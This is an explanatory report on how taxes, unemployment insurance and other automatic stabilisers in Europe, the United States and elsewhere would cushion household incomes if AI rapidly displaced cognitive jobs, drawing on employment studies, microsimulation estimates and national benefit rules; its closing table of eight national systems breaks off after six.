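# How well automatic stabilisers in different countries would absorb a sudden loss of cognitive jobs to AI

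## Automatic stabilisers and the job losses AI could cause

Automatic stabilisers are taxes and benefits that cushion household income when people lose work, without anyone passing a new law. Unemployment insurance is the standard example, and income tax does the same thing less visibly. Suppose an employee earns 4,000 euros a month, pays 1,200 in tax and social contributions, and has 2,800 left. If the employee loses the job, the household's market income (earnings and capital income before taxes and benefits) falls by 4,000. The tax bill drops to zero, and if unemployment insurance pays 1,600, the household's disposable income (the money it can spend) falls by 1,200. Taxes and benefits have then absorbed 2,800 of the 4,000 loss, or 70%, a share that economists call the income stabilisation coefficient.

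A discretionary measure is one that a government or parliament adopts during a crisis, such as the one-off payments many governments sent to households during COVID-19. It can take effect only after officials notice the problem, a majority agrees and somebody builds the payment system, whereas an automatic stabiliser starts with the first claim. But a discretionary measure can be designed for the shock at hand, which a rule written decades ago for factory layoffs may not fit. The distinction is not always clear. Governments often widen a standing scheme in the middle of a recession, and some countries have triggers, which are rules that extend or raise a benefit when an indicator such as the unemployment rate crosses a threshold. Because these rules are agreed in advance, politicians do not have to debate the change during the slump.

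### The instruments

Unemployment insurance is a benefit that people earn through past work or contributions. Workers apply after losing their jobs and receive a share of their previous earnings, up to a ceiling, until their entitlement runs out (known as exhaustion). The money comes from a fund that employers, and in many countries employees too, pay into, usually with state backing.

Means-tested benefits do not depend on a worker's contribution record. A household that applies receives a top-up towards a set minimum, funded from general taxation, for as long as its income, and often its savings, stay below a limit. A partner's salary can therefore rule out a claim.

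Under short-time work, the employer applies for support and cuts hours instead of jobs. The state or the insurance fund replaces part of the lost pay, and the worker keeps the contract and the wage for the remaining hours.

A wage subsidy also goes to the employer, for keeping or hiring someone, but it does not require that hours fall. General taxation normally pays for it. The worker receives an ordinary wage and may never learn that the subsidy exists.

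Wage insurance covers only displaced workers who have taken a new job at lower pay, so those who find no job get nothing from it. Workers must apply, and the government then makes up part of the difference between their old and new pay for a limited time.

To get support tied to retraining, a worker applies for a course through an employment office or a training fund. The state, the insurance fund or sometimes the former employer pays the fees and an allowance during the course.

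Taxes, unemployment insurance and means-tested benefits are generally automatic, at least for people who meet the conditions. Short-time work is automatic in countries with a standing scheme, such as Germany, and discretionary where a government creates one in an emergency. Large-scale wage subsidies have mostly been emergency measures.

### Insuring the household, holding up demand

Automatic stabilisers insure households against lost income. Rent, mortgage and school costs continue when a salary stops, and private insurers sell little cover against unemployment. Stabilisers also support demand in the economy, because people who lose their income cut their spending, which reduces other people's income.

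*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models how layoffs caused by AI reduce demand. The model has one sector with N identical firms. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the sector's output, and a displaced worker recovers a share η of the old wage w through a new job, transfers or other sources. Each job that a firm automates therefore reduces demand for the sector's output by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w. With the paper's illustrative values, λ = 0.5 and η = 0.3, the loss is 0.35 of a wage. A generous benefit might raise η to 0.7, which would reduce the loss to 0.15 of a wage.

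In the model, a firm that automates keeps the whole cost saving but loses only 1/N of the demand it destroys, so every firm automates more than the firms would choose if they acted together. In the central case the excess is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, where k measures how quickly tasks become harder to automate as a firm automates more of them. Since ℓ falls as η rises, paying benefits to displaced workers reduces the excess, but does not eliminate it unless the whole wage is replaced, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue for a tax on automation. Their baseline holds wages fixed and assumes that firm owners spend nothing in the sector, which exaggerates the demand lost when income shifts from workers to owners. The link between replaced income and sales does not depend on those simplifications.

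Supporting demand and protecting household incomes can call for different benefit designs. Households without savings are likely to spend a benefit at once, so a low flat benefit may do a lot to support demand. It does much less for households whose financial commitments are based on a professional salary, and these may be the typical claimants if AI causes the job losses.

### The shock in question

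In the hypothetical scenario considered here, AI takes over a large part of cognitive work (programming, analysis, translation, customer support, administration) within a few years, and the lost jobs do not return. Five features of this scenario determine which instrument would help.

Most recessions are sudden, and a sudden loss of cognitive jobs to AI would look like one for the first few months, with a wave of benefit claims and a fall in tax revenue. Automatic stabilisers respond well to sudden shocks, provided that benefit offices can process the claims. A slow decline would be easier on the system, because firms could shrink by not replacing people who retired.

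Jobs lost to AI would not come back as they do after an ordinary recession, when orders recover and firms hire again, sometimes the same people. Time limits on unemployment insurance are designed for temporary job losses, and so is short-time work, which keeps workers attached to their jobs until demand returns. If a job is gone for good, short-time payments can delay the worker's move to a new one. TD Economics, the research arm of a Canadian bank, sees this risk in Canada, which lost fewer jobs than the United States in past post-war downturns but recovered more slowly. It warns that the country's shock absorbers could become a weakness if a downturn coincides with permanent labour-saving technology.

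The job loss AI could cause is concentrated in a few occupations and sectors. *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l'IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports a ranking by economists at HEC Paris and the Banque de France that puts about 4.5 million French employees in the most exposed group, with accounting, administrative and secretarial staff at the top. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, the French Treasury, 2026) reports that the first redundancies that firms could plausibly blame on AI fell mainly in finance and IT. A recession usually starts in a few sectors as well, often construction and manufacturing, but then spreads to most others. With AI, the national unemployment rate could stay fairly low while employment in one profession collapses, and any rule tied to the national rate would not take effect. Workers in that profession would also be competing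 for the same few vacancies.

A sudden loss of cognitive jobs to AI would reach well-paid workers, whereas recessions tend to hit low-paid and temporary staff hardest. Benefit ceilings therefore matter, because a ceiling that barely affects a shop assistant can leave an analyst with a small fraction of their old salary. Income tax, by contrast, absorbs more of a high earner's loss. The scenario also covers people below the ceiling, since clerks and secretaries, many of whom earn modest salaries, top the French list of exposed jobs.

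Finally, the job losses may come through reduced hiring as much as through layoffs, and the evidence so far points mostly to reduced hiring. If a firm shrinks its accounts department by leaving posts empty, nobody has lost a job in the sense that unemployment insurance requires. Hiring also falls in every recession, but it recovers afterwards.

### The evidence in late 2026

The figures that have drawn most attention come from an American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It followed a fixed set of firms that use the payroll processor ADP from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, and sorted occupations into fifths by how exposed their tasks are to language models. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed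 fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. The study's headline figure of 19% is the shortfall in the exposed group's employment compared with what it would have been had it kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110, with November 2022 as 100). Workers in their late thirties and forties show no such gap, and their employment in the same exposed occupations rose by about 10%. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%, against 6% for the whole sample.

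How much of the 19% is due to AI is disputed. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations was already diverging at times before 2022, notably around the pandemic. Controlling for education makes a bigger difference to the estimate. In a regression comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, the gap for young workers is 17.9 percentage points. It falls to 9.1 after controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation, and to 8.0, no longer distinguishable from zero, after also controlling for interest-rate exposure and remote work. Something other than AI might have reduced graduate employment, or the graduate control might remove the effect of AI itself, since graduate jobs are the ones that language models can do. The ADP sample over-represents large firms and exposed occupations, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in their summary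 of the results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that the gap is smaller in national surveys.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the AI diagnosis flawed, but they were writing about an earlier version of the paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, with a headline figure of 16%. The gap has widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% on the current measure, long after interest rates peaked. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. This makes the gap harder to explain by interest rates alone, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim a causal estimate.

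Hiring in France has followed a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, combined administrative data on hires and contract endings with the bank's survey of firms' AI use. The figures, reported in Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, run from January 2019 to March 2026. After November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed, which comes to roughly 75,000 fewer hires a year in the exposed jobs. But permanent contracts also ended 23% less often in the most exposed occupations and 6% less often in the least exposed. Part of the fall in hiring may simply reflect fewer people leaving, and so fewer posts to fill. The Banque de France notes that total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

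Canada's official researchers do not fully agree. The Bank of Canada attributes the higher unemployment risk in occupations exposed to AI to harder job-finding, since workers there lose or leave jobs about as often as others. The Logic puts the job-finding gap between the most and least exposed workers at 13.9 percentage points in 2025, up from 2.2 in 2015–2019. Statistics Canada is more sceptical. Its *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of exposure. A later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

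The OECD, which took the broadest view, reported "no signs of widespread labour displacement" from firms' use of AI at the industry level in its June 2026 Economic Outlook, as quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *OECD warns of ‘scarring effects,’ recession scenarios*. In most economies, vacancies rose more in the industries most exposed to AI than in others over the year to April 2026. However, industry averages can hide losses in particular occupations, such as when a bank cuts clerks and hires engineers.

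Two well-known comparisons of occupations exposed and unexposed to AI found no effect on employment, but they cannot exclude the possibility that employers turned every hour saved by generative AI into lost employment. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) re-estimated both comparisons from the Current Population Survey, the monthly US household survey. Employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent between 4.1% and 6.3% of their working hours with generative AI from late 2024 to mid-2026, and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. If employers turned all the saved hours into lost employment, the fall in employment per unit of AI time would be 0.36 in the first comparison and 0.35 in the second. The data are consistent with falls of up to 0.39 and 0.45 respectively.

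This shows how imprecise the estimates are, not that the displacement happened. Meng and Chen also assume that all occupations respond alike and made some of their choices after seeing the results. Even if all the time AI saves at its present level of use turned into job losses, employment would fall by around 2%, about as much as in a mild recession. The loss in the scenario above is several times larger. DG Trésor thinks it is too early to determine the total effect, because the technology is so recent and firms still make only modest use of it.

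### Layoffs and missing hires

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite layoffs at the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary, but his explanation is weak evidence that AI caused the cuts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention suggestive findings of more layoffs among AI-exposed graduates in California. In their own payroll data, however, separations fell among young workers, and at least as much in exposed occupations as in others.

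*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labour market in which 300 human job seekers and a number of AI systems apply for jobs at 25 firms that start with eight positions each. Humans find openings slowly, while each AI applicant reads every posting and applies to five firms per period. A firm dismisses a human when an adequate AI is available and twelve periods of wage savings exceed the cost of firing. When AI costs 70% of the human wage, unemployment is 4.1 percentage points higher than in the same market without AI, and 12.2 fewer humans have work.

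To separate job losses caused by layoffs from those caused by lost openings, Fofanah raised the firing cost until no firm dismissed anyone. AI still reduced employment by 5.0 people, solely by filling openings that would otherwise have gone to humans. The remaining 7.2 job losses come from layoffs. Of the people laid off, 94% found work again, but while they searched they competed with everyone else looking for a job.

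When AI costs as much as human workers, firms have no reason to dismiss anyone, yet 27.7 fewer humans work and unemployment rises by 9.2 points, entirely because firms hire fewer people. Cheap AI leads firms to expand and open positions, some of which go to people, whereas expensive AI fills openings without creating many. The effect depends heavily on how much sales grow when prices fall. Unemployment rises by 7.2 points with weak demand growth and by 0.3 points with very strong growth.

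Fofanah calls the model's parameters stylised. Wages cannot adjust in it, and the split of 7.2 to 5.0 is not a forecast for any country. The model is useful for showing that laws against dismissal reduce layoffs but still let firms hire fewer people. When AI cost 70% of the wage, making dismissal prohibitively expensive cut the total loss by more than half, but the remaining loss fell entirely on people looking for work.

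Unemployment insurance requires a contribution record and a date on which the job ended, and a laid-off worker has both. When employers hire fewer people instead, graduates who were never hired have no insurance to claim in most systems. People who are already unemployed, for whatever reason, take longer to find work and are more likely to exhaust their benefits. An accountant whose firm goes bankrupt for reasons unrelated to AI, and who then searches for eighteen months because the employers that once would have hired her now use software, has also lost work to AI. Nothing in her claim would show this, so she would not qualify for a benefit reserved for people who can prove that AI took their job.

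## How much of an income loss each country's system absorbs

Taxes and most benefits depend on how much income a household has lost, whatever the cause. Economists can therefore estimate how a country's system would respond to job losses from AI before they happen. They apply the country's tax and benefit rules to a hypothetical shock and calculate the income stabilisation coefficient.

Let M be the fall in market income and D the fall in disposable income, both added up over all households. The coefficient is

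τ = 1 − D/M

The difference between M and D consists of the tax (T) and social contributions (S) that households no longer pay, plus the extra unemployment insurance (U) and means-tested benefits (A) that they receive. Dividing each by M gives its contribution:

τ = T/M + S/M + U/M + A/M

Because M is a total, one lost salary of 100,000 euros counts as much as four lost salaries of 25,000. If AI mainly displaces well-paid staff, the national figure will therefore largely depend on how the system treats high earners.

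### Unpaid tax and replaced income

A worker who earns 100 and pays 40 in tax has 60 to spend. If she loses her job and receives no benefit, her market income falls by 100 and her disposable income by 60. The coefficient, which is the share of the market income loss that the system absorbs, is then 0.4, even though she has no disposable income left. With a benefit of 30, her disposable income falls by only 30 and the coefficient rises to 0.7, but she still has half as much to spend as before.

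The net replacement rate, which is disposable income out of work as a share of disposable income in the previous job, is zero in the first case and 50% in the second. For a single earner who paid a share t of her earnings in tax and has a net replacement rate of r, the coefficient is τ = t + (1 − t)r, which gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 in the second case. A high tax rate raises the coefficient even if r is zero.

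The coefficient is therefore a poor guide to living standards when earnings differ. In a country that pays a flat benefit of 10 to anyone who loses a job, an analyst who earned 100 and paid 40 in tax has a coefficient of 0.5, as does a clerk who earned 25 and paid 2.5. But after losing their jobs, the analyst lives on 17% of her former disposable income and the clerk on 44% of his.

The coefficient accurately measures how much of the loss moves from households to the public budget. When the benefit is 30, the treasury pays out 30 and loses 40 in tax. After an ordinary recession, tax revenue recovers as jobs return, but if the jobs are gone for good, the treasury's loss continues until the workers find other taxable work.

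### How the simulations work

Economists estimate the coefficient by microsimulation, applying a country's tax and benefit rules to a sample of real households. For EU countries they mostly use EUROMOD, a model that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre maintains. It starts from household survey data on earnings, employment, age and family situation. The researcher chooses a policy year, and the model works through that year's taxes and benefits one by one. For each, it groups people into the unit the rule applies to (a single person, a couple or a whole household), checks who is eligible and calculates the amount. This gives every household's disposable income before the shock.

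The researcher then simulates the job losses. Some studies give more statistical weight to people in the sample who are already unemployed and less to similar people in work. Others pick individual workers, set their earnings to zero and recalculate the household's taxes and benefits, keeping any partner's salary unchanged. Comparing disposable income before and after the job losses gives D and the contribution of each tax and benefit.

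Surveys seldom include the contribution history that determines a worker's unemployment insurance, so researchers must estimate it or rely on the benefits respondents report. The models also hold prices, wages and behaviour fixed, so they leave out effects such as people finding new jobs because benefits are low, or cafés closing because nearby offices have emptied.

### Estimates for Europe and the United States

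*Automatic Stabilizers and Economic Crisis* (Dolls, Fuest and Peichl, 2010) compares the United States with 19 EU countries, treated as a single group, under the tax and benefit rules in force before the 2008 crisis. In one scenario, unemployment rises until total household income has fallen by 5%, and the people who lose their jobs resemble those already out of work. Taxes and benefits absorb 47% of the loss in the EU and 34% in the United States.

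Benefits account for almost all of the gap between the EU and the United States. They absorbed 19% of the loss in the EU and 7% in the United States, while taxes and contributions absorbed 28% and 27%. For every 100 euros of lost earnings, European households lost 72 euros of take-home pay, and benefits replaced 19 of those 72, or about a quarter. American households got back about a tenth of their lost take-home pay. The American figures leave out Extended Benefits, a programme that adds 13 to 20 weeks of insurance in states with high unemployment, though Dolls and colleagues say including it would raise the share of the loss absorbed only slightly.

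Within Europe, the coefficient for the same shock ran from 23% in Estonia and 31% in Italy to 68% in Sweden and 82% in Denmark. Dolls and colleagues applied each country's rules to every other country's population and found that the coefficient varied far more with the rules than with the population. A country's age structure or mix of households therefore can't be the main reason for a low coefficient.

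In *The Role of Income Support Systems as Income Stabilizers in Times of Crisis*, Dolls and Lay (2023) used EUROMOD to simulate unemployment shocks of different sizes and speeds in the EU and the United Kingdom. The small shock raises the unemployment rate by one percentage point for a year and affects people who resemble the existing unemployed. The large shock raises it by five points for two years and affects a cross-section of employees. Each shock has a gradual version, in which people lose their jobs at a steady rate over the whole period, and a sudden version, in which they all lose them in the first month. On average, taxes and benefits absorbed 41% of the small shock when it was gradual and 52% when it was sudden. For the large shock, the figures were 36% and 43%.

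A sudden loss of cognitive jobs to AI would look most like the large, sudden shock. Dolls and Lay say its coefficient is lower than the small shock's because more people exhaust their unemployment insurance over two years than over one. The shocks also differ in who loses work, so exhaustion may not be the only reason. Their explanation for why a sudden shock has a higher coefficient than a gradual one is less convincing. They point out that people who lose their jobs at the start receive benefits for longer, but these people also go without pay for longer, and more of them exhaust their insurance. I would not expect the coefficient to stay higher if the jobs never came back.

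In the large, sudden shock, taxes and benefits absorbed on average 57% of the loss in the Nordic countries and 56% in continental ones such as Germany and France, against 36% in the post-socialist countries and 35% in the United Kingdom and Ireland. EconPol's *British Welfare State Cushions About 36 Percent of Income Losses*, a press release on the same study, gives a range for each country, depending on whether jobs disappear gradually or all at once. Germany's range is 53% to 63% and France's is 38% to 73%, while Italy stays at about 43%. In the United Kingdom, lower income tax absorbs about 15% of the loss, lower social contributions 10%, means-tested benefits 5% to 7%, and unemployment insurance only 1%.

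The highest figure in the study, 80% for Sweden, is better read as an upper estimate. It comes from the small, sudden shock, which lasts only a year and so leaves little time for benefits to run out. Dolls and Lay also used the rules of 2020, when several governments had temporarily widened their support, and they do not say whether they removed the temporary rules. Coady, De Poli and colleagues (2023), in *The Extent and Composition of Automatic Stabilization in EU Countries*, ended their analysis in 2019 and noted that the difference between permanent and temporary rules would matter more for 2020. Sweden probably does have one of the stronger systems, since it came second to Denmark under the rules from before 2008.

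In the most recent study, Bornukova and Riera Mallol (2026) simulated unemployment shocks in all 27 EU countries under the rules of 2014, 2019 and 2025. Taxes and benefits absorbed about 44% of the income loss, ranging from 17% in Bulgaria to 61% in Belgium. The share absorbed hardly changes with the size of the shock, which suggests that the weaker result for Dolls and Lay's large shock has more to do with its length, or with who loses work, than with the number of people affected.

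The OECD working paper *How effective are automatic fiscal stabilisers in the OECD countries?* gives a higher estimate, an average of around 60% across 23 countries, with direct taxes contributing more than either benefits or social contributions.

### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Shock | Rules or data | Share absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolls and colleagues | All gross incomes fall by 5% | Before 2008 | EU 38%, US 32% |
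| Dolls and colleagues | Unemployment rises until total income is 5% lower | Before 2008 | EU 47%, US 34% |
| Coady and colleagues | All market incomes fall by 5% | 2019 | EU 41% |
| Dolls and Lay | Unemployment up 1 point for one year | 2020 | 41% gradual, 52% sudden |
| Dolls and Lay | Unemployment up 5 points for two years | 2020 | 36% gradual, 43% sudden |
| Bornukova and Riera Mallol | Unemployment shocks of several sizes | 2014, 2019, 2025 | EU 44% |
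| *How effective are automatic fiscal stabilisers in the OECD countries?* | Fall in household market income | National accounts | 23 OECD countries, about 60% |

The share of a loss that the system absorbs depends heavily on whether workers lose their jobs or take a pay cut. Someone whose pay is cut by 5% usually can't claim a benefit, but she saves tax at her marginal rate, which in a progressive system is higher than her average rate. If the worker who pays 40 on earnings of 100 pays 50 cents on her last euro, her coefficient is 0.5 after a small pay cut and 0.4 after losing the job without a benefit. Benefits therefore contribute only 1.8 of the 41.3 points in Coady and colleagues' simulation of a 5% fall in everyone's income, while income tax contributes 29.3 and social contributions 10.2.

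The share of an income loss that a country's system absorbs depends much more on its benefits when people lose their jobs than when all households take a pay cut. Dolls and colleagues estimate that Denmark's system absorbs 56% of the loss from a pay cut and 82% of the loss from an unemployment shock, while Estonia's absorbs 25% and 23%. An estimate that spreads the loss evenly over all households is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a well-paid employee loses their whole salary.

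The OECD paper reaches its 60% by starting from total household income in the national accounts and estimating how each tax and benefit responds to the economy, whereas the EUROMOD studies apply tax and benefit rules to individual households. The figure also covers only the immediate effect, before anyone has used up their unemployment insurance. So it is not evidence that benefits replace more of a displaced worker's pay than the EUROMOD studies suggest.

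How long benefits last matters most when jobs do not return, but none of Dolls and Lay's shocks lasts more than two years. Once unemployment insurance runs out, U drops to zero and the household has only the tax saving and any means-tested benefits it qualifies for. In the simulations, those benefits absorbed only 1.4% to 3% of the loss. They pay less than unemployment insurance, and a partner's earnings often rule out a claim. In Germany, only about 30% of people who exhausted their insurance during the two-year shock received them. *Crisis Resilience of European Welfare States* (Eichhorst, Krause-Pilatus and colleagues, 2024), which reports the sudden versions of the same shocks, leaves out housing and family benefits, so some households would get somewhat more support than these figures suggest.

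Dolls and colleagues also assume that everyone claims every benefit they are entitled to. In practice some people don't, so the estimates overstate the benefit part of the coefficient. The tax part is more reliable because tax on a salary stops with the salary and nobody has to apply. The estimates are therefore less affected for high earners, whose coefficient depends mostly on tax.

The year of the tax and benefit rules used in an estimate seems to matter less, at least for total stabilisation. The OECD paper *Automatic fiscal stabilisers* found that indicators of stabiliser strength changed little or moderately over two decades in three-quarters of 35 OECD countries. Bornukova and Riera Mallol also found no significant change in the EU total since 2014. But the part that comes from unemployment benefits has shrunk on average, while the part from social assistance and housing benefits has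 grown. That shift is unhelpful to displaced professionals with savings or a working partner, who are more likely to qualify for unemployment insurance than for a benefit with an income limit.

All these coefficients assume that the government doesn't change tax and benefit rules during the shock. *Fiscal Consolidation and Automatic Stabilization* (Dolls, Fuest and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption for the years after 2007. Counting tax rises and benefit cuts along with the automatic response, it finds that the share of an income shock absorbed in the euro area fell from 48% in 2008 to 24% in 2011. In Greece the share was −93% in 2010, so for each euro of lost gross income, households lost another 93 cents through higher taxes and lower benefits. A tax rise during a slump can make that slump worse while improving the ordinary coefficient, because higher tax rates absorb more of the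 next loss. If AI reduced tax revenue for years, governments could face similar pressure to raise taxes or cut benefits.

### Taxes at the top, benefits at the bottom

Bornukova and Riera Mallol found that the coefficient is about the same across the working-age income distribution, but that income tax does most of the stabilising in the top fifth, while unemployment benefits and social assistance do most of it in the bottom fifth. Coady and colleagues found the same pattern for a general fall in incomes. The example of the analyst and the clerk would suggest this pattern, because equal coefficients can go with very unequal replacement rates.

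Across the EU, taxes and contributions account for 70% of the stabilisation and benefits for 30%, or about 31 and 13 points of the 44% total. So for each 100 euros of lost earnings, households lose about 69 in take-home pay, and benefits replace 13 of that, roughly a fifth. This is an average over all the simulated job losses, including those of people with no insurance. The share replaced must be lower in the top fifth, where benefits contribute less and the coefficient is about the same.

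The 40 in tax that the well-paid analyst no longer pays doesn't help her cover the mortgage, because her household had already arranged its spending around her salary after tax. A country that reaches a high coefficient mainly through high taxes may therefore leave her with very little. For the households most exposed to AI, it is more useful to know how large U is and how long it lasts than to know the coefficient.

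Savings help households keep spending when their income falls. Coady and colleagues tried to account for this with a second measure, the share of the shock that does not reach household spending. If households cut their spending by c for every euro of disposable income they lose, that share is 1 − c(1 − τ). Coady and colleagues estimate it at 84.7% for the EU. With τ at 0.413, this implies that c is about 0.26, so households would cover roughly three-quarters of the lost disposable income by saving less, drawing on savings or borrowing.

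That is plausible for a temporary shock, which is what Coady and colleagues assume. Workers who don't expect to earn their old salary again have good reason to cut back further, and their savings will eventually run out. If c were 0.8, taxes, benefits and savings together would absorb only 53% of the shock before it reached spending. High earners can maintain their spending for longer than others, so a professional's household might keep spending as before for some months and then cut back sharply, perhaps around the time the insurance ends.

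### Simulations of job losses in exposed occupations

The unemployment shocks described so far hit either people like those already unemployed or a cross-section of employees. *Artificial Intelligence and income inequality in Ireland* (Doorley, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026) instead distributes job losses according to each occupation's exposure to AI. Its exposure measure is lower for occupations in which AI is more likely to assist workers than replace them, for example because the job involves responsibility for other people's health.

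In the central scenario, 7% of jobs disappear, a figure taken from a 2023 estimate for the United States. General and keyboard clerks lose 18% of their jobs, customer service clerks 14.6%, IT professionals 13.7%, and business and administration professionals 11.4%. Building workers lose 0.6% and health professionals none. Within each group, the model randomly selects who loses their job, and the results are averages over 50 draws. Those who stay in work get an average pay rise of 2.6%, and the return on capital rises by 0.4 percentage points.

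Doorley and colleagues then applied the Irish tax and welfare rules of 2025 and looked at household incomes a year after the shock. They assume that by then nobody who lost a job has found another and all of them have exhausted their contributory benefits. This assumption is harsh for a short recession but reasonable for jobs that have gone for good. They did not model Ireland's new pay-related unemployment benefit, which could reduce losses in the first months.

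The share of people who become unemployed rises with household income, from 0.7% in the poorest tenth to more than 5% in the two richest tenths. The tax and welfare system offsets almost all of the fall in market income in the poorest two tenths and about half of it at the top. High-income households have steeper losses in the AI scenario than in a shock of the same size spread evenly over all occupations. The result hardly changes with a different measure of exposure.

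The one-half absorbed at the top is an average over everyone in those income groups, most of whom still have a job and got a pay rise. The losses fall on the small minority who lost their jobs, and their households lose far more than the average suggests. Most of the cushion comes from lower tax, because unemployment insurance has run out by then and means-tested benefits go mainly to the lower half of the distribution. Income inequality rises in every scenario Doorley and colleagues ran, even though high-income groups lose most on average, because some households fall a long way down the distribution while others gain.

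Ireland's coefficient is among the lower ones in western Europe, and there does not seem to be an equivalent study covering several countries. *Socio-Economic Performance of European Welfare States in Technology-Induced Employment Scenarios* (Pulkka and Simanainen, 2021) comes closest. It uses EUROMOD to simulate mass technological unemployment in 28 countries, with job losses that depend on each occupation's risk of automation. But its risk estimates date from 2018 and treat tasks that need social or cognitive intelligence as safe, so the occupations most at risk are those that require no specific skills or training, which is nearly the opposite of a sudden loss of cognitive jobs.

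Evidence on earlier automation is more reassuring, though it comes from a different part of the labour market. *Automation and Income Inequality in Europe* (Doorley, Gromadzki and colleagues, 2023) estimated how industrial robots affected wages and employment in 14 European countries between 2006 and 2018, then used EUROMOD to calculate the effect on household incomes. Robots had only minor effects on household income inequality, because other earners in the household and the tax and welfare system absorbed most of the shock. However, robots spread over more than a decade, and a partner's salary offers less protection if both partners work in exposed office jobs.

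*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates how the US federal budget would change if AI permanently reduced the number of workers by 6% over 30 years. It does not simulate individual households, so its results do not give a stabilisation coefficient.

The simulations also leave out people whom firms never hire. A graduate who stays unemployed because a firm uses software instead of hiring her had no salary to lose, so she adds nothing to M or D, and the national coefficient is the same however many such graduates there are.

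## Unemployment insurance: rates, ceilings and duration

For people who had a salary, unemployment insurance is usually the largest benefit after a job loss, and it differs widely between countries. *Options for unemployment insurance* (Mikloš and Xu, 2025), a chapter for the Institute for Fiscal Studies in London, uses OECD figures for a single homeowner without children who earned the average wage. One month after losing the job, this person keeps 55% of their former disposable income in the average OECD country and 12% in the United Kingdom. After five years the OECD average is 22%, because insurance has run out almost everywhere and only means-tested benefits remain. A separate OECD average for a single person is higher, at 58% in the first phase of unemployment and 37% in long-term unemployment, probably because it includes help with rent.

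### From the first claim to exhaustion

Workers need a sufficient work record to qualify for unemployment insurance. To claim New Style Jobseeker's Allowance, Britain's unemployment insurance, an employee must have earned at least £125 a week for 26 weeks in one of the two previous tax years, and at least 50 times that weekly amount in each of them. Someone working 20 hours a week on the minimum wage would qualify. American states set their own tests, which the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws Effective January 2026* (2026) lists. California requires earnings of $1,300 in the best quarter of the year, and Washington requires 680 hours of work. An accountant with five years in the same job would pass all of these tests, but recent graduates and freelancers often fail them.

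The benefit office then works out the reference earnings, the past pay that determines the benefit. Many American states pay a weekly benefit of 1/26 of the worker's earnings in their best quarter, or half of that quarter's average weekly pay. Oregon pays 1.25% of the whole year's earnings, or 65% of the year's average weekly pay. The choice of period matters if an employer cuts hours before cutting the job, as might happen when software gradually takes over the work. A translator who earned $1,200 a week for one quarter and $600 a week for the next three has a reference wage of $1,200 under a best-quarter rule and $750 under a whole-year rule.

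Some countries cap the unemployment benefit and others cap the earnings used to calculate it. Either way, the benefit stops rising above a certain salary. That salary is about $24,400 a year in Mississippi, where the maximum benefit is $235 a week. It is about $28,600 in Florida, $46,800 in California, $90,000 in New York and $120,000 in Washington state. A 50% rate is therefore a poor guide to what a programmer would receive.

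Duration may be the same for everyone or depend on the claimant's earnings record or age. New York gives every claimant 26 weeks. According to CBPP's *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?*, many other states with a 26-week maximum pay for fewer weeks if the claimant's past earnings were low or uneven. Germany, France and Japan pay older workers for longer.

Claimants have to look for work while they receive benefits. In Britain, they sign an agreement with a work coach. The agreement can require up to 35 hours of job search a week, and the jobcentre can reduce or stop their payments if they break it. Michigan has required three recorded work searches a week since July 2026, up from one, according to Michigan Business Network. There is some evidence that such duties work in normal times. OECD's *Unemployment, sickness and disability benefits* cites research in which each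 additional required application shortened unemployment by 3% on average. But if most of the people searching come from the same shrunken occupation, a stricter requirement mainly gives employers more applications for the same few jobs. The duty would then be more useful if applications or training for other kinds of work counted towards it.

Insurance ends at exhaustion, whether or not the claimant has found a job.

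### Eight national systems

The British and American entries in the table below come from 2026 sources. For the other six countries, the table gives the main rules at the start of 2026, with amounts rounded.

| Country | Record needed | Rate | Ceiling | Maximum duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Contributions as an employee in the last two tax years | Flat | £95.55 a week, or £75.65 under 25 | 182 days |
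| United States | Varies by state | About half of pay in most states | $235 (Mississippi) to $1,152 (Washington) a week | 12 weeks in five states, 26 in most, 30 in Massachusetts |
| Germany | 12 months insured in the last 30 | 60% of net pay, 67% with children | Counts pay up to €8,450 a month | 12 months, rising to 24 from age 58 |
| France | 6 months' work in the last 24 | 57% of gross pay for most salaries | Counts pay up to about €16,000 a month; from month 7, a cut of up to 30% for high earners under 55 | 18 months, rising to 27 from age 57 |
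| Denmark | A year's membership of an insurance fund and a minimum of earnings | 90% | About DKK 22,000 a month, a little more in the first three months after a long work record | 2 years |
| Sweden | A minimum of earnings in the past year | 80% for established fund members, falling to 70% and then 65% | Counts pay up to SEK 34,000 a month | 300 benefit days, about 14 months |
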